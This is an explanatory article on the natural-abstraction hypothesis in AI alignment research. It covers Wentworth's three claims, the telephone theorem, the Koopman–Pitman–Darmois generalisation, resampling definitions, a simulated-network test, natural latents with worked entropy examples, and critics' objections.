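# Natural abstractions and the hierarchy of abstractions over a physical system

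## What does the natural-abstraction hypothesis claim?

The natural-abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world has compact summaries, that many different kinds of minds will come to use roughly the same ones, and that everyday human concepts such as "tree" or "water bottle" are among them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), developed the idea in online posts from the end of 2019 and gave it its best-known statement in April 2021. Philosophers have long disagreed about the underlying question of whether categories follow divisions in nature or only the habits of the people who use them.

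### A gas and its temperature

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. A complete description would give the position and velocity of each, which takes six numbers per molecule, far too many to write down. Yet someone who knows only the temperature, the number of molecules and the volume can predict the pressure very precisely. Wentworth opened *What is Abstraction?* (2019) with this example. He used "abstraction" to mean a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some range of predictions and drops the rest. A street map of New York, an example he used again in *Public Static* (2020), omits potholes and building fronts, but people can still use it to answer most questions about routes.

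An observable is a variable that a mind can measure, such as the state of the gas in one corner of its container. A latent variable, or latent, is a variable in a model that nobody measures directly but that explains how the observables relate. The temperature of the gas is a latent, even though we have thermometers, because a thermometer reading is only the state of another small piece of matter. A physicist infers the temperature to explain why thermometers in opposite corners agree.

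Wentworth himself pointed out that the phrase "some range of predictions" leaves a loophole, because any information counts as an abstraction of anything if one chooses the questions afterwards to suit it. He proposed looking for large families of questions that all require roughly the same information, and called the summaries that answer them "natural abstractions". A commenter objected by inventing a word, "ana", for DNA strings whose MD5 hash (a scrambled numerical fingerprint that a computer can calculate from any text) is a prime number. Whether a string is ana is a matter of fact, and a mind with odd enough goals would want the word. The answer in the same thread was that writing DNA in a four-letter alphabet helps with a very wide variety of goals, while knowing its hash helps with very few, which makes naturalness a matter of degree.

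In early 2020 Wentworth replaced the family of questions with a notion of distance. He proposed in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* that an abstraction keeps the information relevant to things far away and discards the rest. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in its arithmetic circuits, because only the input and output numbers matter a few microns away. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat the other stars as point masses. "Far away" can refer to space, time or the number of causal steps between two events.

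### Entropy, mutual information and conditional independence

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. For a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because always guessing heads will seldom be wrong.

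Mutual information is the amount by which that uncertainty falls when one learns a second variable: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X left after learning Y. In an example from Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, somebody flips a fair coin and writes the result on a slip of paper. If the writer never errs, the slip removes all uncertainty about the coin, and the two share 1 bit. If the writer errs one time in ten, they share about 0.53 bits. Two separate coins share none. The measure is symmetric, so the coin and the slip are equally informative about each other.

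Two variables are independent when their mutual information is zero, and conditionally independent given a third variable when their mutual information is zero once the third is known. For example, a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and flips it twice. A first head raises the chance of a second from 50% to 82%, and the flips share about 0.32 bits of mutual information. But a person who knows which coin was drawn learns nothing about the second flip from the first. If X and Y are the flips and Z is the coin, then P(X,Y|Z) = P(X|Z) P(Y|Z), or equivalently I(X;Y|Z) = 0. The flips are observables, and the coin's identity is a latent that accounts for all the dependence between them. Extra knowledge can also create dependence. Two dice thrown separately are independent, but someone who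 knows their sum is seven can work out either die from the other.

The gas resembles the bag of coins, with temperature in place of the coin. Fast molecules in one corner suggest fast molecules in the opposite corner, but given the temperature, the number of molecules and the volume, the exact motions in one corner are almost no help in predicting those in the other. A summary f(X) of the detailed state X of one region is adequate if P(Y|X) = P(Y|f(X)), or equivalently I(X;Y|f(X)) = 0, where Y is the state of everything far from that region. The summary is compact if it consists of far fewer numbers than X.

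### The three claims

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, divided the hypothesis into claims that he named abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility.

Abstractability is the claim, about the world alone, that for most physical systems the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system has. As everyday evidence, Wentworth cites the success of science. Billions of things could affect a sled's speed on a slope, from its weight to the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. In slides for the Topos Institute, Wentworth added that science could not work as it does unless something like this were true fairly often.

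Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures (ways of building something that learns and predicts) will learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the further claim that these summaries are the concepts people already use to think and talk.

Wentworth considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims. To test them, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes simulating a realistic system in detail, working out which information reaches distant parts of the system, and checking whether that information is low-dimensional and whether a person would recognise it. He considered convergence more of a mathematical claim, and work on it should eventually produce theorems about which minds learn which abstractions in which environments. Experiments would still be needed to find out what to prove. For example, researchers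 could train several learners in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the learners. In 2021 he did not have the tools for any of this and was not sure what the theorems should be.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. The world might have excellent summaries that some minds never use, and minds might converge on concepts that leave out some human ones. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thought "justice" was more likely to be left out than "tree", because human ideas of justice depend on social instincts and on an evolutionary history that could have gone differently. Another commenter thought the strong form of the hypothesis was mostly false, because languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the same subject so differently. They preferred a "useful abstraction hypothesis", under which the world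 has a manageable number of good summaries but no single correct set.

Convergence does not require every mind to have every concept. In reply to the comment about justice, Wentworth gave the example of a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator, which would never use the concept "snow". He claimed that natural abstractions are approximately discrete: no two of them are arbitrarily close together, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow cannot have notions that differ only very slightly. This view allows for considerable cultural variety, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute a missing concept to circumstances.

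By 2022 Wentworth had changed the division. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, episode 15), he again listed the convergence of minds and the match with human concepts, but his third part was now that abstractions come mostly from information relevant at a distance. This is a claim about the right mathematics, and it could be false even if minds do converge for some other reason. He had also become more confident about abstractability, which he judged "basically proven" in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* for worlds in which each thing directly affects only its neighbours, provided that his proofs held up. That judgment seems too strong, because the proofs were sketches and, by his own account, he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary, while abstractability is mostly the claim that this dimension is low.

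One argument for shared concepts, at least among people, comes from how children learn words. A one-megabyte image consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8 million possible images, each of which might or might not count as an apple. A learner with no prior leanings would need roughly that many labelled examples, but babies need only one or two. Wentworth argued in the AXRP interview that babies must start with some notion of what sorts of things are likely to have words, and that natural abstractions would supply it. A commenter on a later post, *Natural Latents*, attributed much of this efficiency to hierarchy, since a child who sees five dogs already knows about objects, animals, heads and legs, and has only a few differences left to notice. The arithmetic shows that learners begin with a short list of candidates, but not whether that list comes from the world or from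 a brain that all humans inherit. One would expect very different minds to share the list only if it comes from the world.

Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because people state their wishes in concepts. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about quantum fields, so anyone who wants a machine to respect those wishes has to find the concepts inside the machine or translate them into its terms. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth observed that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees without showing where the trees are. Yet neural networks that learn only to predict often have a single unit, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. If "tree" is a natural abstraction, any predictor with limited capacity should be expected to do this. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that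 a broad class of such systems would come to represent human values in a similarly simple way, but only about a 10% chance that this route would produce an aligned system in the short term. *Convergence of abstractions*, by other researchers, also predicts that alignment will be easier if the environment determines the abstractions, but calls the approach far from a sufficient plan.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI-safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers in the field at between one and ten. The work it lists includes natural latents, which are latents that two observers must share under certain conditions, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which deals with many latents at once.

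### Parts and kinds

Concepts form hierarchies in which "higher" can mean two things. In the part–whole ordering, each step *is part of* the next. In a gearbox, Wentworth's example in *Anatomy of a Gear*, atoms make up small patches of metal, patches make up a gear, a few gears make up a module, and the modules make up the gearbox. In the kind ordering, each step *is a* case of the next. A gear is a rigid body, and a rigid body is a physical object. The kind "gear" includes all the gears in the gearbox as well as those in a clock on another continent.

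Moving up in scale need not mean moving up in generality, or the reverse. A gearbox is larger than the gears inside it but isn't a more general kind of gear, and "rigid body" is more general than "gear" even though many rigid bodies are smaller than gears. A gear has every property that all rigid bodies share, but it need not have the properties of the gearbox it belongs to, such as a gear ratio.

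Abstractions arise in both orderings, from different observables. Within a turning gear, the motion of the atoms in one patch is almost no guide to the motion in a distant patch, except that their average motion gives the gear's rotation speed and so, roughly, the average motion everywhere else in it. A patch of n atoms has 3n velocity components, but one number can replace them when predicting the motion of distant patches. The observables here are patches of a single gear. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth compared this with the concept "pencil". Someone who does not know that pencils usually have a graphite core inside a wooden case can learn this from many different pencils and then apply it to many others. In this case the observables are whole pencils around the world, and they share a fact about the kind.

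His theorems suited the gear better than the pencil because they described systems in which influence passes from neighbour to neighbour, as in a piece of metal. He left the question of how pencils are recognised as a kind of object for later work on models without that local structure.

The part–whole ordering raises the question of which level to describe. A reader of *Anatomy of a Gear* asked why Wentworth chose gears rather than modules of several gears. Wentworth answered by imagining that a hammer breaks the middle gear. Someone who has modelled the machine gear by gear can keep most of the model, because the gears above the break still turn together and so do those below it. He conceded that the choice makes little difference in such a simple machine.

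"Tree" and "agent" both rank high in the kind ordering, and each summarises a great many instances. But in the AXRP interview Wentworth distinguished mathematical abstractions, such as "agency" and "information", from physical ones, such as "water bottle" and "sunglasses". He suggested that a theory of abstraction and some further mathematics ought to be enough for the mathematical ones, while the physical ones might also require a lot of data about our particular world. He had come to the subject through the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar, and through financial markets. People describe both as having goals and a model of their surroundings, though they have almost nothing physical in common.

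Trees have much in common because of their shared origin. In his replies to the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth imagined the Earth gone and a single tree left over. Much of that tree's DNA sequence would no longer help predict anything far away, so it would not be a natural abstraction. The sequence can be a natural abstraction as long as many genetically similar trees exist. The concept "an Earthly tree" therefore seems to depend on one population with one history. A mind in a distant galaxy that had never encountered the Earth would have no use for it, but might still need the concepts "market" and "agent". Why do such general concepts differ in this way, and is the difference sharp or a matter of degree?

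## Why would a physical system have compact summaries?

The temperature of a gas can replace a description of all its molecules because almost everything else about them soon stops mattering to anything far away. Billiards shows how quickly this can happen. Each collision multiplies a small error in a ball's path by roughly the distance to the next collision divided by the ball's radius. If that ratio is 30, seven collisions multiply the error by about 22 billion. The gravity of a player walking round to the other side of the table moves a ball by only a few billionths of a metre in a second, yet after seven collisions that is enough to change which balls hit each other, while the number of balls on the table remains as easy to predict as before.

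Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a similar example in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). The task is to predict the velocity of particle 57 in a box of gas after a long time. The best available prediction is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard spread of velocities for particles with a given average energy. No forecaster, however intelligent, can improve on it without knowing the starting state almost perfectly and simulating the whole history. Even a far more intelligent forecaster would therefore need the concept of energy, or something equivalent to it.

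### The telephone theorem

Wentworth turned this idea into a theorem in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), which he named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The last player usually hears nonsense, though it may be about as long as the original message. The theorem concerns a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, a sequence in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The argument has four steps:

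1. Mutual information with M₀ never rises along the chain, so I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ). A player cannot know more about the original message than the player who whispered it to them.
2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero. If it starts out finite, it must approach some limit, so links far along the chain lose almost nothing.
3. If a link loses nothing, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ are equally informative about M₀, and P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.
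4. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the list of probabilities that someone who knows Mₙ should give to each possible M₀. Anyone can calculate this list from either of the two neighbouring variables and will get the same result. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint, and it carries all the information that Mₙ has about M₀.

For example, someone flips a fair coin and writes the result on a slip of paper that is randomly red or blue. A second person copies the slip, a third person copies the copy, and so on. Each copyist writes down the wrong result one time in ten but always uses paper of the same colour. After n copies, the chance that the last slip shows the true result is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2.

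| Copies | Chance that the slip is right | Bits about the coin | Bits about the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 | 1 |

The total falls from 2 bits towards 1, and the remaining bit is the colour. More careful copyists would only delay the loss. If they erred one time in a hundred, the coin's result would take about eleven times as many copies to fade by the same amount.

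Wentworth applies the theorem to a physical system by dividing it into nested layers, called Markov blankets, that each separate everything inside from everything outside. Physical influences are local, so heat from a toaster has to pass through every layer of air on its way to a thermometer across the kitchen. The air is cooler further away, but an observer can correct for this predictable difference, so only unpredictable noise, such as small draughts, destroys information. The layers can also be moments in time. In a sealed box of gas, chaos erases information about the motions of individual molecules, while the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same from one moment to the next.

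The constraint does not have to be exact at any particular layer. Wentworth's example is a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length, with a typical error of 1 mm in each, and throws away the original. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. The errors partly cancel in the average length of each generation. This average typically differs from the original length by 0.71 mm after one generation and 0.87 mm after two, and the typical difference approaches 1 mm as the generations continue. If the person cut only one new piece each time, the typical error would reach 10 mm after a hundred generations and keep growing. Many copies can therefore preserve information that a single noisy chain would lose.

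### Sufficient statistics and the exponential family

Even when the conserved quantities are known, we still have to describe how the details vary around them. A list of probabilities for every arrangement of a large system would be impossibly long. Wentworth hoped to avoid this with a theorem from the 1930s about sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the information in the data about an unknown parameter. For example, someone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a million measurements can keep only the sample mean and variance.

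Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, published one of the original versions of the theorem, and Pitman and Darmois reached the result independently. It concerns independent draws from one distribution. Under certain technical conditions, the summary can stay the same size as the sample grows only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family:

P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ) · Σᵢ g(Xᵢ)) · Πᵢ h(Xᵢ)

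Here Θ is the unknown parameter, the Xᵢ are the data, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The summary is the sum of g(Xᵢ), a short list of numbers computed from each data point. For a normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²). The Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape but much heavier tails, is outside the family. Estimating its centre without losing information requires keeping every measurement.

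The parts of a physical object are not independent draws, so in 2021 Wentworth generalised the theorem to systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarise all the information the system contains about Θ, most of the variables must still fit the exponential form, with fewer than k²D exceptions. Here k is the largest number of variables needed to separate any one variable from the rest. In a circuit of simple logic gates, k can be as low as 6, so a three-number summary would allow fewer than 108 exceptions among perhaps millions of variables.

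Physicists describe gases with exponential distributions whose exponents contain conserved quantities such as energy. In a September 2021 update on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth guessed that most abstractions have this form and that the telephone theorem would supply the conserved quantities. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed his work in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). He later told them that his proof of this guess was wrong and that he thought the claim was 80% likely to be false.

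Soares objected, more basically, that the generalised theorem assumes what most needs explaining, which is that the data have a small summary. A small Θ does not guarantee this. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution is a single number, but data drawn from it have no short summary. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap" and that he had kept confusing a small Θ with a small summary.

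The theorem also applies less widely than it might seem. *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that data that are not independent can have compact summaries without fitting the exponential form. In its thought experiment, a sheet of carbon one atom thick contains two isotopes arranged in hexagonal cells. The sheet's area and mass give the number of atoms and the share of each isotope. Several models fit both measurements perfectly but make different predictions about the mixture inside individual cells, and only one of the models is exponential.

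### Information that survives resampling

The telephone theorem gives a summary for one chosen sequence of layers, and another sequence might give a different summary. In 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that does not require layers. It starts with a set of variables whose joint probabilities are known. One picks a variable at random, replaces its value with one drawn from the probabilities implied by all the others, and repeats this many times. The abstract information is the information that the final values still contain about the initial ones, written I(X⁰;X^∞). Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, though they usually want the values to stop depending on the initial ones as quickly as possible.

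Wentworth applied the procedure to human genomes. If all the other genomes have the same DNA letter at a position, the redrawn genome will have it too. If a tenth of them have a mutation, the redrawn genome will have it about a tenth of the time. Redrawing preserves what the genomes have in common but not one person's particular combination of rare variants.

How much information survives repeated redrawing depends heavily on the number of variables. Suppose that 10,000 people measure a stick, each with a typical error of 1 mm, and that each round redraws first the stick's length and then all the measurements. After 100 rounds the average measurement will have drifted by only about 0.14 mm. With four people it would have drifted by about 7 mm. In any finite system where every combination of values is possible, enough rounds will erase all the information, so the definition gives an exact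 answer only for infinitely many variables. The definition can also keep too much information. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to Chan, Lang and Jenner's review, gives the example of a system in which every variable has exactly one duplicate. Redrawing one variable at a time would then preserve every detail, however trivial. Redrawing several at once solves this, but nobody has a principled way to choose how many.

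### A simulated network

In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth tested whether summaries are small. He simulated a network of 50,000 variables spread over a flat surface and linked to their neighbours. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables that directly influenced it, plus normally distributed noise. He pictured this as a solid object whose parts push and pull on each other while heat jostles them.

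Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and calculated the covariance between every variable in one and every variable in the other. Singular value decomposition splits the resulting table into separate patterns. Each pattern links a weighted combination of variables in the first neighbourhood to a weighted combination in the second, and its singular value measures its strength. The number of singular values above zero is the number of variables that a complete summary needs. The five largest were about 599,000, 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. He attributed the smallest values to rounding error and concluded that the summary needed at most seven variables and probably about three.

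Wentworth then compared the first neighbourhood with a third one elsewhere in the network. The singular values began at about 750 billion, 59 billion and 250 million, then dropped to 2,239 and 15. About three variables again seemed to be enough, and two of them were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. This agreement matters because a summary that changed with every distant observer would be a poor candidate for a shared concept. When he enlarged a neighbourhood, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the summary stayed the same size, so the summary was not just a list of those variables.

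He had also tried to make the test hard by choosing link strengths at the border between two extremes. With weaker links, noise would have erased everything over a distance, and with stronger ones a single pattern would have dominated the whole network. In networks with random links, where any two variables are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and did not agree as reliably.

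The steep fall is good evidence that networks of this kind have small approximate summaries, but the exact count is less certain. A singular value of a covariance table depends on how much the variables vary as well as how closely they are related, so a small singular value may belong to a combination that hardly varies but that the other neighbourhood predicts well. The network also had no feedback loops. *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025) finds that in networks with feedback loops, connections dominated by a single pattern do not guarantee simple behaviour once the network receives outside input.

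Wentworth hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear. He gave up within six months, because chaos depends on long loops that bring a system back close to an earlier state, and examining one small region cannot reveal those loops. He and a colleague later tried to calculate the abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and reported that this "basically did not work". A similar attempt on a neural network that generates images worked "quite well", but at the time he had not written up either experiment.

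### How much do the theorems prove?

The telephone theorem shows that whatever information survives a long chain must be carried by conserved quantities, but it doesn't show that there are only a few of them. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the theorem also applies to a chain that loses no information. A hard disk is close to such a chain, since it can preserve trillions of separate bits from one day to the next. Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a large system interact "only via some relatively low-dimensional summary".

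He conceded the point in his reply. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as more or less implying low dimension, and he now thought this "arguably not true in general at all". The intuition works for a gas, which has few conserved quantities, and physicists can use renormalisation to show that most details matter little at large scales in some other systems. But the size of the summary has to be established separately for each kind of system.

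A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics nearly tautological. The function fₙ is by definition the best prediction of M₀ from Mₙ, and the theorem gives no general method for finding a summary as easy to understand as temperature. It also keeps M₀ fixed, so it does not show that one summary of a nearby object is enough to predict many different things far away. Chan, Lang and Jenner also point out that none of the theorems shows that different minds will learn the same summaries, or that abstractions come in separate units such as "tree" and "car".

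They also object that the theorems describe infinite distances, whereas people use most abstractions at moderate ones. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing next to the machine but not to anyone in another galaxy. In the slips of paper example, suppose the copyists also got the colour wrong one time in a million. The colour would be almost intact after a thousand copies and almost lost after a million, so the theorem's limit would contain nothing. Yet colour would obviously be the right summary for someone a hundred copies away. In their appendix, the critics suggest looking for plateaus, which are ranges of distance over which the amount of surviving information hardly changes.

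Soares made the same complaint about the resampling definition. It is supposed to explain concepts such as "window" by what all the other windows reveal about any one of them, but there are only finitely many windows. He also found a case in which the mutual information in larger and larger finite systems approached a different value from the one in the infinite system. Physicists often use equations that work for finite systems and fail at infinity, but here the opposite was true. He thought somebody could probably repair the theorem, and he liked the direction of the research, but he felt Wentworth had oversold his results. Wentworth agreed that finite systems were the right target and had recently been working on them. He defended his rough proofs by arguing that making a theory rigorous before finding the right version of it wastes effort.

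Wentworth and his critics, Chan, Lang and Jenner, did not settle how to divide a system into variables. The critics imagined two particles that are always on the same side of some point. The particles' positions share information, but if the same system is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, those two variables may share none. Wentworth answered that physics is local, which strongly favours dividing a system into small patches of space. The critics doubted this, because physicists often find the centre of mass a reasonable variable.

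### Would a simple universe abstract well?

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, argues that we should expect compact summaries because simple universes are more likely than complicated ones. The usual measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description. If a universe contains chemicals, organisms and markets that follow fairly simple laws of their own, a program could store the high-level course of events and then add corrections for the details. This shortens the program because describing two variables X and Y together takes H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y) bits, which is fewer than describing them separately if they share any information. The high-level laws need not hold perfectly, since the program can use some extra bits to record exceptions such as the collapse of a government.

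A commenter replied that if the lowest-level laws and the starting state are simple, they already generate the whole history, and a program that also described organisms and markets would only be longer. Ruthenis accepted this and revised the argument. If the starting state consists of real numbers, ever more distant decimal places matter as time passes, just as tiny errors do in billiards, so a longer history requires a more detailed starting state. Knowing that organisms exist later would narrow down those digits considerably, so describing the organisms might be the shortest way to specify those digits.

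The commenter thought this version predicted, at least in principle, that the decimal places would have no short description of their own. But if we should expect universes with long, patternless starting states, it is surprising that the fundamental laws are so simple. The argument also depends on how complexity is measured. Some measures do not count random noise, and under those the high-level patterns might not reduce the complexity at all. Even if the argument succeeds, it favours only universes with some high-level regularities. Another commenter observed that a chaotic world could contain patterns that a mind might exploit but that hardly resemble human concepts.

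## When are two observers guaranteed to share a concept?

Two observers can make exactly the same predictions and still explain them with different concepts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. This challenges the natural-abstraction hypothesis because, if many sets of concepts fit the same predictions, different minds have no obvious reason to settle on the same set.

The bag of two bent coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, is a small example. Alice explains a pair of flips by which coin came out of the bag. Bob has never considered that there might be two coins. He thinks the first flip is fair and the second matches it 82% of the time. They agree on the probability of every pair of flips, so repeating the experiment will never show that either of them is wrong. But Bob's model does not contain Alice's concept. He explains the second flip using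 only the first, and knowing the first flip still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it was.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and his research partner David Lorell worked out what Alice's latent must be like for her to be sure that she could calculate it from Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, and agree on how to divide what they see into those two. Their latents may be completely different, as long as each accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

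### Mediation and redundancy

A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once M is known, that is, if I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0. If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the bias mediates between the rolls.

A latent R is redundant if either observable alone determines it, meaning that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, or equivalently that H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂) are both zero. For example, each small patch of a bicycle's frame in a photograph shows the bicycle's colour, so the colour is redundant over those patches. When either condition holds only approximately, the quantities that should be zero measure the error in bits.

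A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions, each of which is easy to meet alone. A complete copy of X₁ always mediates, because someone who has the copy learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁, but it usually contains too much to be redundant. A constant, such as the number 7, is always redundant, because anyone can state it without looking at anything, but it usually contains too little to mediate.

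In the bag example, the identity of the coin mediates between two single flips but is far from redundant. Suppose each observable is instead a batch of eleven flips. Guessing the coin from the majority of a batch is wrong only about three times in 10,000, and the average uncertainty about the coin after seeing one batch is about 0.0015 bits. The coin is now a natural latent to a good approximation. Bob could still use the whole first batch as his latent instead of the coin, but Alice could then tell from it almost certainly which coin it was.

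### A mediator determines everything redundant

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, compares the mediator to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. If information is present at both ends and the pipe is the only connection, the information must have gone through the pipe.

When both conditions hold exactly, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of the mediator M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both functions equal R, so they always equal each other. Two independent variables that are always equal must be constant. R therefore has a single value for each value of M, which means that M determines R.

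The approximate version keeps track of the errors:

1. The uncertainty about R given M has two parts, H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁). The last term is at most H(R|X₁).
2. X₂ almost determines R, so R can reveal little about X₁ that X₂ would not. This gives I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₂).
3. Together, H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell derive the same bound from diagrams that show which variables depend on which.

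Wentworth and Lorell had already given short proofs of several properties of natural latents in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024). A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, because any other mediator contains all its information. A natural latent also mediates, so it determines every redundant latent and is the largest of those. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other and can differ only in how they label their values, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

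If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from Bob's, because Bob's latent is a mediator. No other kind of latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use a copy of X₁ as his latent, since a copy always mediates. If Alice can calculate her latent from anything Bob might use, she must therefore be able to calculate it from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone. Her latent is then redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

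Alice's latent is guaranteed to be calculable from Bob's, but she may be unable to reconstruct his, because it may contain a great deal that hers does not. Each is guaranteed to be calculable from the other only if both are natural. This condition is necessary only if Bob can use any mediator, including a complete copy of X₁. Real minds have limited memory and rarely keep such a copy, so two of them might well share a concept that isn't a natural latent.

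### An exact example

Suppose that X₁ and X₂ each take a value from 1 to 4, with these joint probabilities:

| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The probabilities fall into two blocks, {1,2} and {3,4}. Someone who sees that X₁ is 2 knows that X₂ is either 1 or 2, so either variable determines the block label, which makes the label redundant. Within a block, all four combinations are equally likely, so X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The label therefore also mediates between the variables, which makes it a natural latent. Each variable has an entropy of 2 bits, and the label is the 1 bit that they share. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he has 2 bits, and Alice can calculate her label from them by checking whether his number is greater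 than 2.

Now suppose the variables still always fall in the same block but are equal 90% of the time. The label is as redundant as before, but it no longer mediates, because the variables share another 0.53 bits of information within each block. Nothing more detailed than the label can be read off both variables with certainty, so this system has no exact natural latent.

In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the two observables obey a deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given this shared value. The telephone theorem also gives deterministic constraints, but only in the limit of a long chain. A natural latent requires a constraint between two particular observables at a finite distance.

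Even slight noise breaks an exact constraint. If X₂ landed in the wrong block one time in a million, someone who saw X₂ could no longer be certain which block X₁ was in. But the error would be only about 0.00002 bits, and the theorem would still guarantee that any exact mediator determines X₁'s block to within that amount. Most interesting cases are approximate in this way.

### Two batches of coin flips

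*Natural Latents* gives a numerical example. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median, except when the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves the first median in doubt when the bias is in a range about 0.06 wide around one half. This suggests an error of about 0.06 bits, and a full calculation gives 0.058.

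Wentworth and Lorell use an error of 0.058 bits for both redundancy conditions, so their theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median with no error, so counting each condition's error separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. This is fairly close to the true uncertainty about the median given the bias, which is about 0.041 bits.

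The median is not a natural latent here because it does not mediate between the two batches. Someone who knows only that heads were in the majority would still learn a lot about the second batch from hearing that the first contained 900 heads. The bias, stated to about the precision that 1,000 flips allow, comes much closer to meeting both conditions.

### Gases, dice and slow changes

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate natural latent. It mediates between distant chunks of the gas, and any chunk much larger than a molecule is enough to estimate it precisely.

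Whether the die's bias is redundant depends on how many rolls each observable contains. A single roll gives little information about the bias, so the bias is not redundant over individual rolls. Any 999 of the 1,000 rolls give almost the same estimate, which is a weaker form of redundancy, but the proven error bound then grows with the number of observables. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another is better.

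In a Markov chain, a natural latent appears when part of the state changes much more slowly than the rest. Over some intermediate period, the fast part becomes nearly independent of its starting value while the slow part hardly changes, so the slow part is an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end of the period. For example, if copyists get the colour of a slip wrong one time in a million, the colour is a natural latent between the original slip and the hundredth copy, with an error of about 0.0015 bits. Natural latents therefore largely address Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection that earlier theorems only described infinite distances.

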